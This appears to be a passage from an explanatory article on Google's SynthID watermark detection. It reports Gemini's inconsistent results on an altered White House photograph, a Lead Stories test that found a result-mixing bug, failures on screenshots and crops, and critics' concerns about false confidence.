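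A media reporter at The Washington Post also noticed, without using special software, that the newspaper McConnell was holding matched the Post's sports page for that same day, so the photograph could hardly have been three years old. Critics had taken the blurry newsprint as a sign of AI, but Stamm said that distance, viewing angle and ordinary camera compression would explain it.

### Other checks where the watermark helped

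Fact-checkers had been using SynthID's watermark for months before the McConnell case, which TNW called its first high-profile success. In Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* (2026), the watermark showed that someone had made or edited the picture with Google's AI. The more decisive evidence was that the picture had been online since at least February, three months before the march.

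In June, PolitiFact (2026) checked a picture that supposedly showed a Californian voter casting ballots for many different people. Gemini reported that Google's AI had generated or edited it, and the Gemini logo was still visible in the bottom right corner. Full Fact's *Election candidate's AI videos and clips of Muslims praying* reports that SynthID was in both the pictures and the sound of four similar videos, which makes it less likely that someone had added an AI soundtrack to real footage.

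### Three answers about one photograph

The best-known failure happened in Gemini in January 2026, when the portal was still limited to testers. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the official White House account on X posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong crying.

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that the outlet's journalists asked Gemini to check for SynthID in the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept then published a story saying that the White House had posted a picture altered with Google's AI.

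A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result, and asked for the files. The journalists sent them and ran the check again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although they had named it in their question, and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fitted Noem's version but not the one they had asked about.

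Less than an hour later, they tried a third time. Gemini now said that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture, though another company's AI might have.

Google did not explain the three answers. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager, said the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy" and that nobody there had been able to reproduce the first result. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question, but the journalists had not kept it. They could only describe it and supply the files so that Google could search its logs. When checking a file in a chatbot, it therefore helps to save the question as well as the answer.

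There was little doubt that someone had altered the picture. Noem's version showed a different expression, Levy Armstrong's lawyer said that he had been there and that she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. A spokesperson replied that "the memes will continue." It was unclear whether Google's AI had made the change.

Outsiders could not settle that because they had no other way to look for the watermark. The first answer may have been a false alarm, or the picture may have carried the watermark and the third check missed it. Gemini may also have given its first answer without a proper result from the decoder, since its second answer did not mention SynthID even though the question was about it. Telling these possibilities apart would have required the decoder's own output or Google's logs.

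### The test that confused Gemini

Lead Stories found a more consistent fault that July. When its staff checked a video, Gemini first reported a watermark in the file, but in later chats it reported none. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes how the site found a cause.

Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, prepared four files whose origins were certain. Gemini made a picture of a confused-looking robot and animated it into a short video. For comparison, Schenk supplied an ordinary phone photograph of a confused-looking fact-checker and a brief video of the same person. Lead Stories then opened four separate chats and uploaded two files to each, one after the other, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark:

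| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer for the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI picture | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. Other staff reproduced the fault with different files. It also happened with files of different types, so an unmarked picture could make Gemini miss the watermark in a video uploaded after it. After each question, a message showed that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, so users had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

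Lead Stories advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July, Google told the site that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm it. An older Gemini check needs repeating unless the file is known to have been the first in its chat.

The Lead Stories fault does not fully explain what happened to The Intercept. It would have produced the same answer for all three files, but in the first check Gemini gave Noem's photograph a different answer from the other two. Still, the journalists may have uploaded their files together, and in the second check Gemini described the wrong picture, which suggests some confusion between files.

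### What a standalone site can fix

For a Gemini check to work, Gemini has to send the correct file to the decoder, the decoder has to judge it correctly, and Gemini has to report that judgement accurately. The Lead Stories fault was almost certainly in Gemini's steps, because the same file got a different answer depending on what the user had uploaded before it. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results between calling the detector and replying.

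The standalone portal avoids this kind of error because it has no chatbot, which could fail to run SynthID when asked or add a guess about whether a scene looks real.

On the day the portal opened to the public, Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested Gemini on a picture made with Google's AI in which Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton appeared with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini answered that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, when the whole scene was fake. The portal doesn't identify which parts of a picture are real, so it could not have made that mistake, but it also could not have shown that the whole scene was fake.

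Chatbots also make mistakes about pictures when no watermark is involved. In a Full Fact trial, most of the chatbots asked about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window wrongly said it was real. Full Fact found 39 major errors in the trial's first five months, including some about wars and royal disputes. These errors are not evidence of how well or badly SynthID's decoder works.

A website can't correct the decoder's mistakes, so the portal can still miss a damaged watermark or report one that isn't there. Full Fact published its investigation of the five politicians' pictures on 21 October 2026, three months after Google fixed the fault that Lead Stories had found. If the decoder caused those disputed results, using the portal instead of Gemini would not have prevented them. But some of the politicians may have been mistaken, since a staff member could have edited a picture with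 AI without telling them.

### Photographs of screens, crops and screenshots

The EBU saw Google's detector miss a watermark in a photograph of a screen. Photographing a screen changes a picture much more than saving it does, because the camera records the screen's pixel grid and any glare or tilt, then processes and compresses the result. The EBU didn't report how often such photographs escape detection.

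eWeek tried a few files in Gemini and on OpenAI's page. Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's AI but found nothing in one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's page recognised an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it, and found nothing in pictures from Gemini.

Two of these misses happened only because the tool belonged to the wrong company, a problem the portal avoids. The missed screenshot is more worrying, because people often share pictures as screenshots and the watermark in the fake McConnell picture reportedly survived being screenshotted. Screenshots vary in size and quality, and eWeek's test was too small to show whether this failure was rare.

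People can also deliberately remove or forge watermarks, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* points out. According to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, Kohli said that Google had expected attacks on any widely used detection method and designed SynthID to withstand them. Google does not promise that the mark will always survive, even in ordinary use.

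### What researchers and critics object to

Soon after Google announced the portal, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), from RMIT University and Queensland University of Technology in Australia, raised two main objections in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*. They argued that, strictly speaking, the tool detects a watermark that some companies add, not AI-generated content itself. They also objected that users had to juggle several tools because each company was building its own detector. For example, the portal would not recognise something made with ChatGPT.

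The partnerships in place by October 2026 partly address the second objection, since users can now upload a file once to the portal instead of checking it separately with Google's and OpenAI's tools. But Meta and ByteDance still have separate systems. The first objection still holds because the portal checks only for watermarks.

Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also distinguishes a durable watermark from a solution to misinformation. A French summary of the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, says the mark held up well to alterations and compression, but that incompatibility between platforms limited its usefulness. The article appeared in July, before the portal let the public check several companies' marks in one place.

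Other critics worry more about how people will use the results. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Polish technology magazine iMagazine makes a similar argument about the portal in *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026). It calls the portal a trap that will give malicious people the best certificate of authenticity, because audiences may take a missing watermark as proof that a fake is real.

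The portal's FAQ warns against that reading, but people can post a screenshot of the result without the warning. Gemini went further for The Intercept and called an altered picture authentic, so the worry about false confidence is reasonable. Neither objection shows how often people are misled this way.

### Why fact-checkers still use it

Fact-checkers increasingly need quick ways to check AI-made media. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reported that false AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checked. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, told PoliticsHome for *How AI-generated video threatens democracy* that marking AI content was part of the "scaffolding" needed to deal with the problem.

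In its newsletter *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more*, Snopes says it uses SynthID in practically all its stories about fake pictures because it is convenient, but advises against using it as the only source of information. Schenk, who found the fault in Gemini, still called a watermark a very strong indicator that someone had used AI.

Some journalists prefer the watermark because the alternatives are worse. Gizmodo's *Those Viral Photos of Elon and Zuck Are AI* described Gemini's check as "actually really useful" and most other AI image detectors as unreliable. Social media labels have problems too. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, from a publication that investigates digital deception, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere removed metadata that many platforms rely on, and that cropping defeated some labels. Mantzarlis was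 not testing SynthID, but the finding helps explain why fact-checkers want a mark that is part of the picture.

Courts may need stronger evidence than newsrooms do. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* assessed three text watermarks, including a version of SynthID's, against the Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. The watermarks fell short, but the study covered only text, so it doesn't settle whether a court should accept a result from the portal.
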